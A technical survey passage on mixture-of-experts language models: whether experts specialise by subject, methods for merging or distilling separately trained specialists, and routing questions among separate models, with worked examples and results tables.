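If experts don't specialise by subject, they may specialise in some finer way. Lasy and colleagues looked for this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. For gpt-oss-20b, the list had 131,072 entries. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as a grammatical construction or a type of disease.

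For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it. A language model described each feature, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. If its features were a random assortment, they should fall into about

$$50\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

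clusters. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for the other model, OLMoE-1B-7B. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

Expecting an expert to stay within one cluster is strict, since a real law expert might well cover contracts, courts and tax, which could fall into separate clusters. But eleven clusters are hard to fit within any single subject. The averages are still well below 16.6, so the features in an expert are more closely related than a random selection would be.

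Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features share an expert because they rarely occur together. A recipe seldom contains C code, so one expert can store a separate operation for each and use the one that fits the input. Two kinds of C code would appear together much more often, so their operations would interfere with each other. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing how often features occur together and retraining a model.

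To test descriptions of what each expert does, one study had a language model describe when the router picks the expert, based on 45 features. A second model then used the description to predict the expert's use on new text. The F1 score combines the share of predicted uses that were real with the share of real uses that the model predicted. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and predicting "used" every time would score 0.26. The features therefore explain routing better than tokens do, but much of it remains unexplained, and both models are far smaller than the largest mixture-of-experts models.

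### Coherent paths through mixed experts

A token passes through one set of experts in each layer, and the sequence of experts can have a clear meaning even if no single expert does. For example, a hypothetical model has two MoE layers with two experts each.

| Text | Expert in layer 1 | Expert in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | A | C |
| Recipes | A | D |
| Poems | B | C |
| Chess reports | B | D |

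Each path handles only one kind of text, even though every expert handles two unrelated kinds. Real models have many more paths. For each token, gpt-oss-20b uses four of the 32 experts in a layer, which gives 35,960 possible sets in one layer and about 1.3 billion combinations over two.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) reports this pattern in six MoE designs. The method splits each token's vector into a part that determines the router's choice and a part that has no effect on it, like the third number in the "court" and "enzyme" example. Surface details, such as the token's identity and the text's language, were mostly in the second part. The first part represented a more abstract function, which changed from layer to layer. Tokens that took the same path therefore tended to share a function, even across languages. A colon took one path when it introduced a list or explanation,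 another when it marked a type in program code, and a third when it separated hours from minutes.

Some of this coherence is unsurprising. Dividing tokens into millions of small groups will produce purer groups than dividing them into 32 large ones, and tokens that get the same experts at every layer probably have similar vectors throughout. Grouping tokens by the part of the vector that drives routing also gave clearly purer groups than grouping them by the whole vector, which is more telling. But even a perfectly coherent path is not a subject specialist, because a task like separating hours from minutes comes up in law, biology and train timetables.

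### Subject structure in images

The best evidence that experts specialise by subject comes from models that read images as well as text. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, studied three of these models: Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma-4 26B-A4B. Many experts received mostly one type of input. When the test contained equal numbers of text tokens and image patches, 462 experts in the Qwen model received at most 5% of their tokens from text.

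Comparing token vectors within each type of input showed that an image patch's nearest neighbours were more likely to share its data set, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures, than its average colour or position. A text token's nearest neighbours were more likely to share its part of speech than its data set. The vectors therefore grouped images by subject but text more by grammar, which fits the weak subject preferences in text-only models.

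Microscope slides and satellite pictures also differ in texture, which average colour doesn't capture. To better separate meaning from appearance, Marsili and colleagues compared 200 classes of everyday objects within a single data set. Classes closer in meaning tended to share more experts. Jellyfish and sea slugs, for example, shared many even though their pictures look different. The correlation between semantic distance and expert overlap was −0.38, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation in overlap.

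Their method for finding subject experts, ExpertLens, needs no examples from the subject. An expert's row in the router table, $w_i$, points towards the kind of vector for which the router picks it. A model also has an output table, $U$, which normally converts the final vector into a score for every word. Multiplying the two,

$$s_i = U w_i$$

gives a score for each word according to how well it matches the expert's row. If a language model judges that at least nine of the ten highest-scoring words relate to medicine, the expert counts as medical. In one layer of the Qwen model, the experts chosen in this way were most active on the matching data sets, except that the match was weaker for mathematical text. However, the top ten words only reveal an expert's strongest association. An expert labelled medical could still have the many other roles that Lasy and colleagues found.

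Marsili and colleagues then fine-tuned the Qwen model in turn on mathematics, medicine and remote sensing (pictures from satellites and aircraft). They trained only the chosen experts and the layers that all tokens share, and compared this with training the same number of random experts or the whole model. The table gives accuracy after each stage.

| Experts trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
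|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ExpertLens | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Random, same number | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| All | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |

The chosen experts did as well as the whole model and trained four times as fast on average. They beat random experts by 3.8 points in mathematics but only 0.6 in remote sensing. In another comparison, experts drawn at random from those ExpertLens had not chosen matched the chosen ones in mathematics. This result is hard to explain if the label picks out the experts that hold the model's mathematical ability.

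ExpertLens also applied the label "mathematical" very broadly, to 2,768 experts. Training them along with the shared layers meant updating 47% of the model's parameters. In a separate test, training the mathematical experts alone gave a score of 52.2% in mathematics. Also training shared components (the router, parts of the attention layers and the output table) raised it to 66.1%.

### Cutting a model down to coding

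If a model uses a limited set of experts for a subject, developers should be able to delete the rest. Jha (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B in *Half the Experts, All the Code*. He measured how much each expert contributed on a mixture of 70% coding and 30% general samples, then deleted half the experts in every layer without retraining. The table gives the share of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval+ that each model solved at the first attempt.

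| Experts kept | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Half, by the best rule for that model | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| Half, those most specific to coding | 20.1% | 64.0% |
| Half, at random (average of three draws) | 26.8% | 14.2% |

With the best selection rule, neither model lost a statistically detectable amount. On a second set of 378 problems, Qwen lost 4.5 points, more than chance would explain, and Gemma lost 0.8. The main damage was outside coding. Qwen's perplexity rose from 5.2 to 12.0 on general chat, but only from 5.4 to 5.5 on code. Jha cites earlier work in which half the experts were enough for machine translation.

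The third row of the table counts against reading this as evidence for coding experts. For that row, Jha ranked experts by the ratio of their contribution on the coding mixture to their contribution on general text, which should put any coding specialists at the top. The resulting models were poor, and the Qwen model did no better than with random experts. Jha attributes this to the ratio discarding experts that contribute heavily to every kind of text and handle things like syntax and formatting. Those experts resemble the standing committee, and coding evidently depends on them as much as other tasks do.

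In the invented example with four experts, pruning can preserve program code even though no expert specialises in it. A developer would keep experts A and C, which handle all the code, and delete B and D. Recipes and poems would each lose one of their two experts, and chess reports would lose both. But A also handles recipes and C also handles poems, so neither is a coding specialist. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about pruning results and about experts that seem to belong to one language. Such findings show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else.

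Removing more experts caused more diffuse damage. With only a quarter of its experts, Qwen solved 78.7% of the HumanEval+ problems. If the missing experts each held particular pieces of coding knowledge, the full model should rely on them more for the problems that the pruned model failed. On average, it sent only 1.0 percentage point more of its routing weight to the deleted experts on those problems, a difference that could be chance. Jha then trained the router and the shared layers without changing the remaining experts. The score rose to 84.1%, recovering about half of the loss, so part of the loss came from how the rest of the model used those experts.

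No selection rule worked best for both models. On Qwen, the best rule was to keep the experts whose output, weighted by the router's probabilities, was largest on average. On Gemma that rule gave 76.2%, and keeping the experts with the most routing weight was much better. Similarity between experts is also an unreliable guide to which ones to keep. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found that the experts chosen for the same token overlap substantially in the directions they represent, but adding the later ones still improved next-word prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons. The other 15 were inconclusive.

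Deleting experts is also a worse way to save memory than quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, unless memory is very tight. In Jha's comparison, the full Qwen model at about 3 bits per parameter took up 17.1 GB, less than the 19.75 GB of the half-size model at 8 bits. It did about as well on HumanEval+ and significantly better on the second set of problems. At about 13 GB, the full model had to drop to roughly 2 bits, and it scored 84.8% on HumanEval+ against the half-size model's 91.5%. There was no clear difference on the second set.

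### Experts are not subject specialists

Most of these findings are compatible if those about single experts are separated from those about groups. A single expert can serve many unrelated purposes, while a large group of experts, or a path through several layers, is strongly associated with one. The results for images and text may differ because satellite pictures have little in common with microscope slides, whereas legal and medical texts share a grammar and most of their words. The findings still conflict directly on how much an expert's label reveals about what it does. One way to settle this would be to apply the methods of Lasy and colleagues to the multimodal models and count how many unrelated features each "medical" expert also responds to.

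A standard MoE model is therefore not a collection of subject specialists. It has no law expert, for example, that someone could take out and run alone. Even Jha's coding model, the closest thing to a specialist extracted in these studies, kept all the attention layers and 19 billion of the original 36 billion parameters, including many experts that the full model also uses for general text. When an MoE model beats a dense one, the result supports adding capacity and using it selectively, but not dividing knowledge by subject.

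## Joining and distilling separately trained specialists

Developers can divide an MoE model's knowledge by subject, which ordinary training doesn't do. They can train specialists separately and join them in one network, or train one network so that its experts form subject groups. They can also train a single model to imitate several specialists and then use it in their place.

A useful measure of success is recovery, the share of the specialists' improvement that the single model keeps:

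$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{combined}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{specialist}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{start}}$ is the score of the model the specialists started from. If training takes a specialist from 50 to 60 and the combined model scores 58, recovery is 80%. High recovery means that one model can do the specialists' work, but not that the specialists were worth training, because a generalist trained with the same data or computation might have done as well.

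### Training copies of one model apart

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, proposed a simple procedure:

1. Train one model, the seed, on mixed text.
2. Copy it once for each domain, such as court opinions or scientific papers.
3. Continue training each copy on its own domain, with no communication between copies.
4. Combine the copies' predictions.

For the last step, the system estimates how likely the text so far is to belong to each domain and weights the specialists' predictions accordingly. Suppose legal and medical text are equally common, and the legal specialist gives the text so far four times the probability that the medical specialist does. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the legal specialist gives "court" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and the medical specialist gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.42.

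The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for models of 1.3 billion parameters, all trained with the same number of updates. The second row shows an earlier design in which the domains have separate feed-forward networks but share everything else.

| System | Eight training domains | Eight new domains |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Separate feed-forward networks only | 13.7 | 17.6 |
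| Branch-Train-Merge | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Branch-Train-Merge without a trained seed | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge with randomly divided text | 17.4 | 20.4 |

Here a collection of specialists beat a generalist with the same training budget. The comparison is less even at running time, because the collection has 10.4 billion parameters and running all eight specialists takes about eight times as much compute as running the generalist. But the best-fitting specialist alone also did slightly better than the generalist on the training domains, with a perplexity of 13.8. The extra parameters can't be the whole explanation, because the version in the last row had just as many but its models did not specialise.

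In a larger experiment with 64 domains, the specialists together performed about as well as a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with 2.5 times as much computing time. However, these models are small, and low perplexity is only loosely related to good performance on tasks.

### Turning the copies into experts

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, kept the separate training but combined the resulting models into one network. They made three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. The feed-forward networks of these copies and of the original became the experts in an MoE model. They averaged all other parameters, including those in the attention layers, across the four models. They then added a router and trained the whole network on a mixture of all the data.

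The table shows each specialist's score only for its own domain. The ordinary MoE began with four identical copies of Llama 2's feed-forward networks and had no separate training stage. It and the dense generalist were trained on the same data as Branch-Train-MiX.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | World knowledge | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the starting model | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
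| Specialist in that domain | 29.2 | 36.0 | 39.5 | |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 43.4 |
| Dense generalist | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary MoE | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

Branch-Train-MiX recovered about 90% of the specialists' gains in mathematics and code and did better than the Wikipedia specialist on world knowledge. Joining the specialists also reversed the kind of heavy forgetting that their separate training had caused. The code specialist's score on a trivia test, for example, had fallen from Llama 2's 58.5 to 29.9.

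The new model beat the dense generalist by 3.4 points. The ordinary MoE gained 1.8 of those points from its extra capacity alone, so training the specialists separately added at most 1.6. When the models were compared at roughly equal computation instead of equal data, the new model's lead over an ordinary MoE fell to 0.6 points (47.9 against 47.3), which could be chance. Separate training let the model process more than twice as much text in the same time, because the copies never had to wait for one another.

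In shorter runs, freezing the experts during the final stage, so that only the router and the shared layers could change, made almost no difference to the average score. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues built each expert from pieces of all four models, the average fell from 34.7 to 22.2. The useful knowledge evidently stayed in each specialist's own feed-forward networks, and the joint stage mainly trained the rest of the network to use it.

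### Joining experts without pooling the data

The final stage of Branch-Train-MiX needs everyone's data in one place. A hospital or a publisher may be unable to share its data for legal or commercial reasons. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which such owners train experts on their own machines and share only the parameters.

All owners start from the same public model. Each owner builds a small MoE model with two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward networks. The owner trains one copy on their own data and keeps the other copy and all the attention layers frozen. Because every new expert learns to work with the same frozen parts, the new experts are more likely to work with each other.

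The owners also build the router in pieces, each training only the row for its own expert. The row starts as the average of vectors that represent samples of the owner's documents. Stacking the rows joins the experts. Because each new expert has been trained alongside only the public one, Shi and colleagues subtract a small amount from the new experts' scores to keep them from receiving too many tokens. Owners can also identify public documents that resemble their private ones, and a short training run on those improves the router.

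In their first experiment, Shi and colleagues joined experts in mathematics, code and educational text to a public model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares the result with MoE models trained on the pooled data. An MoE needs about twice the computation for the same amount of text, so they ran one comparison with equal computation and one with equal data.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
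|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Specialist in that domain | | 50.4 | 22.4 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Pooled MoE, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Pooled MoE, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo recovered all of the gain in mathematics but only 76% of the gain in code. With seven private data sets, it recovered 90% in mathematics, 81% in code and 73% in writing poems, though it beat the news specialist at writing news. The paper's claim that FlexOlmo matches or surpasses its specialists in their own fields is therefore overstated.

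FlexOlmo does better than training on pooled data when computation is the limiting factor, but worse when data are. An organisation that could legally pool everything and pay for the extra training would gain 3.7 points over FlexOlmo. For owners who can't pool their data, the alternative is the public model, which FlexOlmo beats by nearly 11 points.

An owner can also withdraw by removing its expert. In one test, removing the news expert hurt news writing but had little effect on unrelated tasks. Sharing parameters can still leak some training data. Shi and colleagues extracted near-copies of 0.7% of sampled training documents from a FlexOlmo model with the mathematics expert, compared with 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on them.

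### Training experts together in separable groups

Sorting data into domains in advance requires someone to define the domains. Wang, Bhagia and Min avoid this in EMO by assuming only that the words in a document usually concern the same subject. EMO trains as a single model from the start, but all tokens in a document must use experts from the same limited pool.

If $p_t$ is the list of probabilities the router gives the experts for token $t$, and the document has $L$ tokens, the pool is

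$$\mathcal{D} = \operatorname{Top}_d\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)$$

The pool consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average probability over the document. Each token then uses its top $k$ experts within the pool. In the invented example below, the document has three tokens, the pool has two experts and each token uses one.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
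| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. A standard model would have sent token 2 to expert 4, but here the token has to go to expert 1. Over many documents, this pushes experts that handle the same subject to become useful as a group.

Balancing load over only a few documents conflicts with limiting each document to a pool of experts, and it made training unstable, so EMO balances load across many documents. With 128 experts and pools of 32, four documents whose pools don't overlap can use every expert equally. EMO also varies the pool size at random, because a model trained only with pools of 32 did poorly with other numbers of experts.

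The comparison with a standard MoE is unusually well controlled because both models had the same design, with 1 billion active parameters out of 14 billion, and were trained on the same trillion tokens of text.

| Test, using all experts | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
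| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the full models as matched, which is roughly right, but EMO scored lower on four of the five measures. It scored lower on the same four in a separate pair of runs with 130 billion tokens, so the restriction probably does reduce performance slightly.

The benefit appears when a user keeps only the experts that matter for one subject. With 25% of its experts, EMO lost about 1 point on subject tests, and with 12.5% it lost about 3. The standard MoE lost about 10 and 15 points at those sizes. On MMLU, where guessing scores about 25, losing 15 points would leave the standard model barely above chance. EMO scored 39.9 with 16 experts per layer, keeping 84% of the full model's lead over guessing.

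A single example question, with a few worked demonstrations, was enough to pick a good group of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. EMO's clusters had themes such as health or US politics, while the standard model's were closer to "prepositions" and "proper names".

These averages leave out the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which collects questions that fit no subject. On those questions, EMO's small groups did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. This is expected if each group specialises, since a miscellaneous set of questions needs many groups at once.

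In a preliminary test, Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately from the rest of the model, then put the group back. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the group did on its own. FlexOlmo's specialists also often lost some of their gains when they were combined.

### Specialists as teachers

Distillation goes further by training a single model to imitate the specialists and then discarding them. It has become common in post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni were made by training domain specialists and distilling them into a generalist. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process for V3.2's successor, except that on-policy distillation entirely replaced a stage of reinforcement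 learning on mixed tasks.

In this method, the model being taught, called the student, learns from its own answers. In the version with several teachers, training repeats four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt from a known domain, such as mathematics.
2. The specialist for that domain reads the answer.
3. At each position, the specialist gives the probabilities with which it would have chosen each next token.
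4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The usual loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $p(v)$ as the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ as the specialist's, it is

$$\ell = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The loss is zero when the student and the specialist assign the same probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or about 0.31. Only the second term is positive, because the student gives the second token four times the probability that the specialist does.

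Comparing every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so some developers use only the token the student wrote and score it by $\log(q/p)$. In the example, the first token scores 0.41 and the second −1.39, so training encourages the first and discourages the second. The average score over the student's choices is −0.31, the full-vocabulary value with its sign reversed. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with seven specialist teachers, uses this single-token method. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the full vocabulary and twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. The teachers don't all fit on the processors together, so the system keeps copies in ordinary memory and loads one at a time.

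The simpler alternative is to fine-tune the student on the specialists' answers. The Solar Open 2 report argues that such a student gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an unusual error in the third line of a proof, the specialists' correct proofs don't show how to continue from there.

Developers could also skip specialists and apply reinforcement learning to all domains at once. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) argues against this because the domains' updates may interfere with one another, and says that training on one domain after another makes the result depend on the order. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that its model trained on mixed tasks was well balanced but fell short of the best achievable results in some areas, so its developers distilled specialists into that model.

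### How close the student comes

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared a student with each of its six specialists. All seven began as the same further-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Capability | Starting model | Specialist | Student, plain distillation | Student, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
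| Business tasks with tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 78.9 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.5 | 69.6 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| Average recovery | | | 30.0% | 97.0% |

Plain distillation recovered less than a third of the gain and left the student worse at using tools than before. With the full recipe, the student scored no more than a point below any specialist. The average recovery of 97% slightly overstates the result, because it includes perception, where the student beat the specialist by more than a point. On the other five capabilities, recovery was about 90%. Four of the six capabilities were measured only with private tests at Kuaishou, the Chinese video company where most of the team works.

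The student starts as the average of the starting model and all six specialists. Training mostly uses questions that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model does not, and it weights each specialist equally in the loss. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as an extra teacher, which keeps the student from drifting and losing what it had already learned. A short final stage concentrates on any capability that still lags.

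In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined why plain distillation does so badly. They trained specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. At every size, the student distilled from all three specialists did no better overall than the best student distilled from just one. The instruction specialist's scores for the student's tokens varied far more than the mathematics specialist's, so they had much more influence on training. For the 4-billion-parameter student, instruction following initially supplied 94% of the combined gradient, dominating much as the task with more examples did in the one-parameter example.

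Their remedy multiplies the scores from each domain by

$$w = \frac{\text{spread of scores in the whole batch}}{\text{spread of scores in this domain}}$$

and keeps $w$ between 0.25 and 4. The table shows recovery, calculated from the average scores in the three domains, for this and three other methods.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain on-policy distillation | 32% | 41% | 27% |
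| On-policy distillation with rescaled scores | 60% | 76% | 53% |
| Adding the specialists' parameter changes to the starting model | 107% | 86% | 74% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 109% | 128% | 120% |

Rescaling helped a lot, but both simpler methods did better. Adding up the parameter changes requires no further training. Li, Jiang and colleagues note that these methods used different amounts of text and computation. The fine-tuned students also learned from answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, the same limit as in the tests, while the on-policy students trained with a limit of about half that.

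Liang and colleagues found the reverse order. Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovered only 10.7%, while the best method of merging parameters recovered 42.3%. They argue that simple methods work when specialists stay close to the starting model, as they tend to after reinforcement learning alone. Their own specialists had also been through large-scale supervised fine-tuning, which changes a model more, as the experiments on mathematics training found. But the two distillation studies also used different models, tasks and amounts of training, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only how far the specialists move from the starting model.

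The results of both studies show that one model can hold most of what several specialists learned after they branched off. They leave open whether training specialists was the best way to produce that model, because neither study's main comparison includes a generalist trained with reinforcement learning on all the domains at once, using the same total computation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) suggests that breadth still helps at this stage. Of its five specialists, the strongest overall were the two that had been fine-tuned on several domains before specialising.

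### What the successful methods share

All of these methods begin with a broadly trained model or train broadly throughout. A common starting model, or seed, matters more when developers average the specialists' parameters than when they combine their predictions. Without a trained seed, Branch-Train-Merge still beat the generalist when it combined predictions, though by much less on new domains. But when Li, Gururangan and colleagues averaged the parameters of specialists that didn't share a trained seed, perplexity rose into the thousands. Two networks trained from scratch may store the same feature in different places, in which case averaging them destroys it. Even a seed trained only on JavaScript code gave slightly better results than the generalist, so the seed didn't need to be good at the specialists' subjects.

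Distillation compares models' outputs, so it is less sensitive to where each model stores what it has learned. But a student still has difficulty learning from a specialist if the two seldom favor the same tokens. Liang and colleagues measured how many of the 32 most likely next tokens the student and each specialist had in common. The overlap ranged from 69% to 86% at the start, and averaging the models first raised it by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

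It is less certain that specialists need a shared trunk, meaning layers that they all use. Branch-Train-Merge has none when it runs, yet it predicted text better than the design that shared everything except the feed-forward networks. But it did worse on actual tasks than Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo, which share their attention layers and can combine different experts at every layer. The clearest evidence for a shared trunk is that FlexOlmo's average score fell to 38.8, below that of the mathematics specialist alone, when the owners didn't train alongside the frozen public model.

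Some joint training is valuable, but it need not involve every parameter. Branch-Train-MiX did as well with its experts frozen during joint training, so only the router and shared layers needed it. When Shi and colleagues tried Branch-Train-MiX with only public data in the joint stage, it scored 40.0, only about 3 points above the public model. FlexOlmo avoided this problem by preparing the experts in advance to work together. Timing also matters. When Wang, Bhagia and Min introduced document pools only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, the model scored 38.8 on MMLU using a quarter of its experts, compared with 41.4 when pools were used from the start.

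The last stage needs mixed data, and that data has to be balanced. Plain distillation used prompts from every domain and sent each to the right specialist, but one domain still dominated. In Branch-Train-MiX, the router nearly stopped using the code expert when training didn't include load balancing. The score on a coding test was 19.5 without load balancing and 27.4 with it. Joining specialists in one network brings back the competition for shared parameters that separate training had avoided, so developers have to manage interference at the end instead of throughout.

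## Routing among separate models

Developers can avoid this competition by keeping the specialists as separate models and adding a component that selects which to use. Each specialist's owner can then replace it without retraining the rest. But the system works well only if that component selects the right specialist.

### Picking, escalating and merging

In the simplest design, a router sends each question to one model. Unlike the router inside an MoE model, it makes one choice for the whole question. Most routers are small classifiers. Nearest-neighbour routers need even less training because they look up similar past questions and pick the model that did best on them.

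A cascade runs a cheap model first and checks its answer. If the answer seems good enough, the system returns it. Otherwise, it sends the question to a more expensive model.

Other systems send the question to several models and have one model merge the answers. This design usually takes the most compute because all the models run on every question.

### How accurate a router must be

Suppose a legal and a medical specialist each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own domain and 50% in the other's. A generalist answers 85% correctly in both. If the router picks the right specialist for a share $r$ of the questions, the pair scores

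$$0.9r + 0.5(1-r) = 0.5 + 0.4r$$

which equals the generalist's 0.85 when $r = 0.875$. The router can therefore be wrong at most once in eight questions. With a perfect router the pair leads by 5 points, while with a router that guesses it trails by 15.

In general, if specialists score $a$ in their own domain and $b$ outside it, and the generalist scores $g$, the pair wins only if

$$r > \frac{g-b}{a-b}$$

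| Specialist, own domain | Specialist, other domain | Generalist | Router accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 85% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 85% | about 93% |
| 90% | 50% | 89% | 97.5% |

Routing errors do less harm when the specialists have kept some general ability, which is one more reason to build them from a generalist. The last row shows how quickly the demands on the router rise as the generalist improves.

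A developer can also keep the generalist as a fallback. If the router gives a question probability $p$ of being legal, the legal specialist's expected score is $0.5 + 0.4p$. This exceeds the generalist's 0.85 only when $p$ is above 0.875, so the system should use the specialist only then. If the router's probabilities are accurate, this system does at least as well on average as the generalist alone, though it requires storing three models.

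### Questions that need both domains

Whether a doctor was negligent in prescribing a drug is both a medical and a legal question. Suppose an answer is right only if both parts are right, and errors on the two parts are independent. Each specialist is then right $0.9 \times 0.5 = 45\%$ of the time, and the generalist $0.85^2 \approx 72\%$. A router can't improve on 45%, because it has to pick one of the two specialists. If more than about 15.5% of questions are like this, the generalist beats the pair even with perfect routing.

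A coordinator could instead split the question and send each part to its specialist, which would raise the score to $0.9^2$, or 81%. To beat the generalist, it would have to split the question and recombine the answers correctly at least 89% of the time. That is difficult here because the legal part depends on what a competent doctor would have known, which is a medical question. Ngo made a similar objection to Drexler's separate services.

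### Cascades and cost

Suppose the cheap model in a cascade costs a tenth as much as the large one and answers 70% of questions correctly, and the large model can correctly answer 60% of the rest. If the check on the cheap model's answers is perfect, 30% of the questions go to the large model. The cascade then scores 88% and costs 40% as much as using the large model for everything. It may beat the large model, which can miss questions that the cheap one gets right. If the check accepts a third of the cheap model's wrong answers, the cost falls to 30%, but the score falls to 82%.

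The saving disappears if the cheap model is right only 10% of the time, because nearly every question then requires paying for both models. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on how much cascades can save.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) built an early cascade of commercial models. It trained a small language model to score answers (*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, 2026). An optimiser chose the order of the models and the score needed to stop at each one. The cascade matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, and on one benchmark it matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the price. Such large savings were possible because prices in 2023 could differ by a factor of 100 between models.

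Like FrugalGPT, *RouteLLM* (2024) mainly saves money. Before either model answers, its router estimates the probability that a strong model would give a better answer than a weak one, and it uses the strong model only if the estimate is high enough. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the router's training data came from 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples.

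### Routers against the best single model

Recent benchmarks also test whether routing improves quality. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on ten benchmarks, using 13 leading models from 2025. The ideal router in the table, which is possible only in hindsight, picks the cheapest model that answers each question correctly, if there is one.

| System | Average score | Cost relative to GPT-5 |
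|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 53.5 | 42% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7 | 47% |
| GPT-5, the best single model | 66.0 | 100% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | 89% |
| Avengers-Pro, the best router | 68.6 | 106% |
| The best model for each benchmark | 69.2 | 101% |
| Ideal router | 85.7 | 18% |

Avengers-Pro sorts past questions into 64 groups by similarity and sends each new question to the model that did best on the relevant group. It scored 2.6 points higher than GPT-5, and with other settings it matched GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost. About 70% of its net gain came from one benchmark of software repairs, on which GPT-5 scored 17% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35%. A developer could have got most of the net gain with a rule that sends software repairs to Claude.

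The commercial router OpenRouter did much worse, averaging 49.7 on the nine benchmarks it could run. GPT-5, one of the models it could route to, averaged 65.6 on the same benchmarks.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the ideal router. Nearest-neighbour lookup was among the best methods on all five benchmarks.

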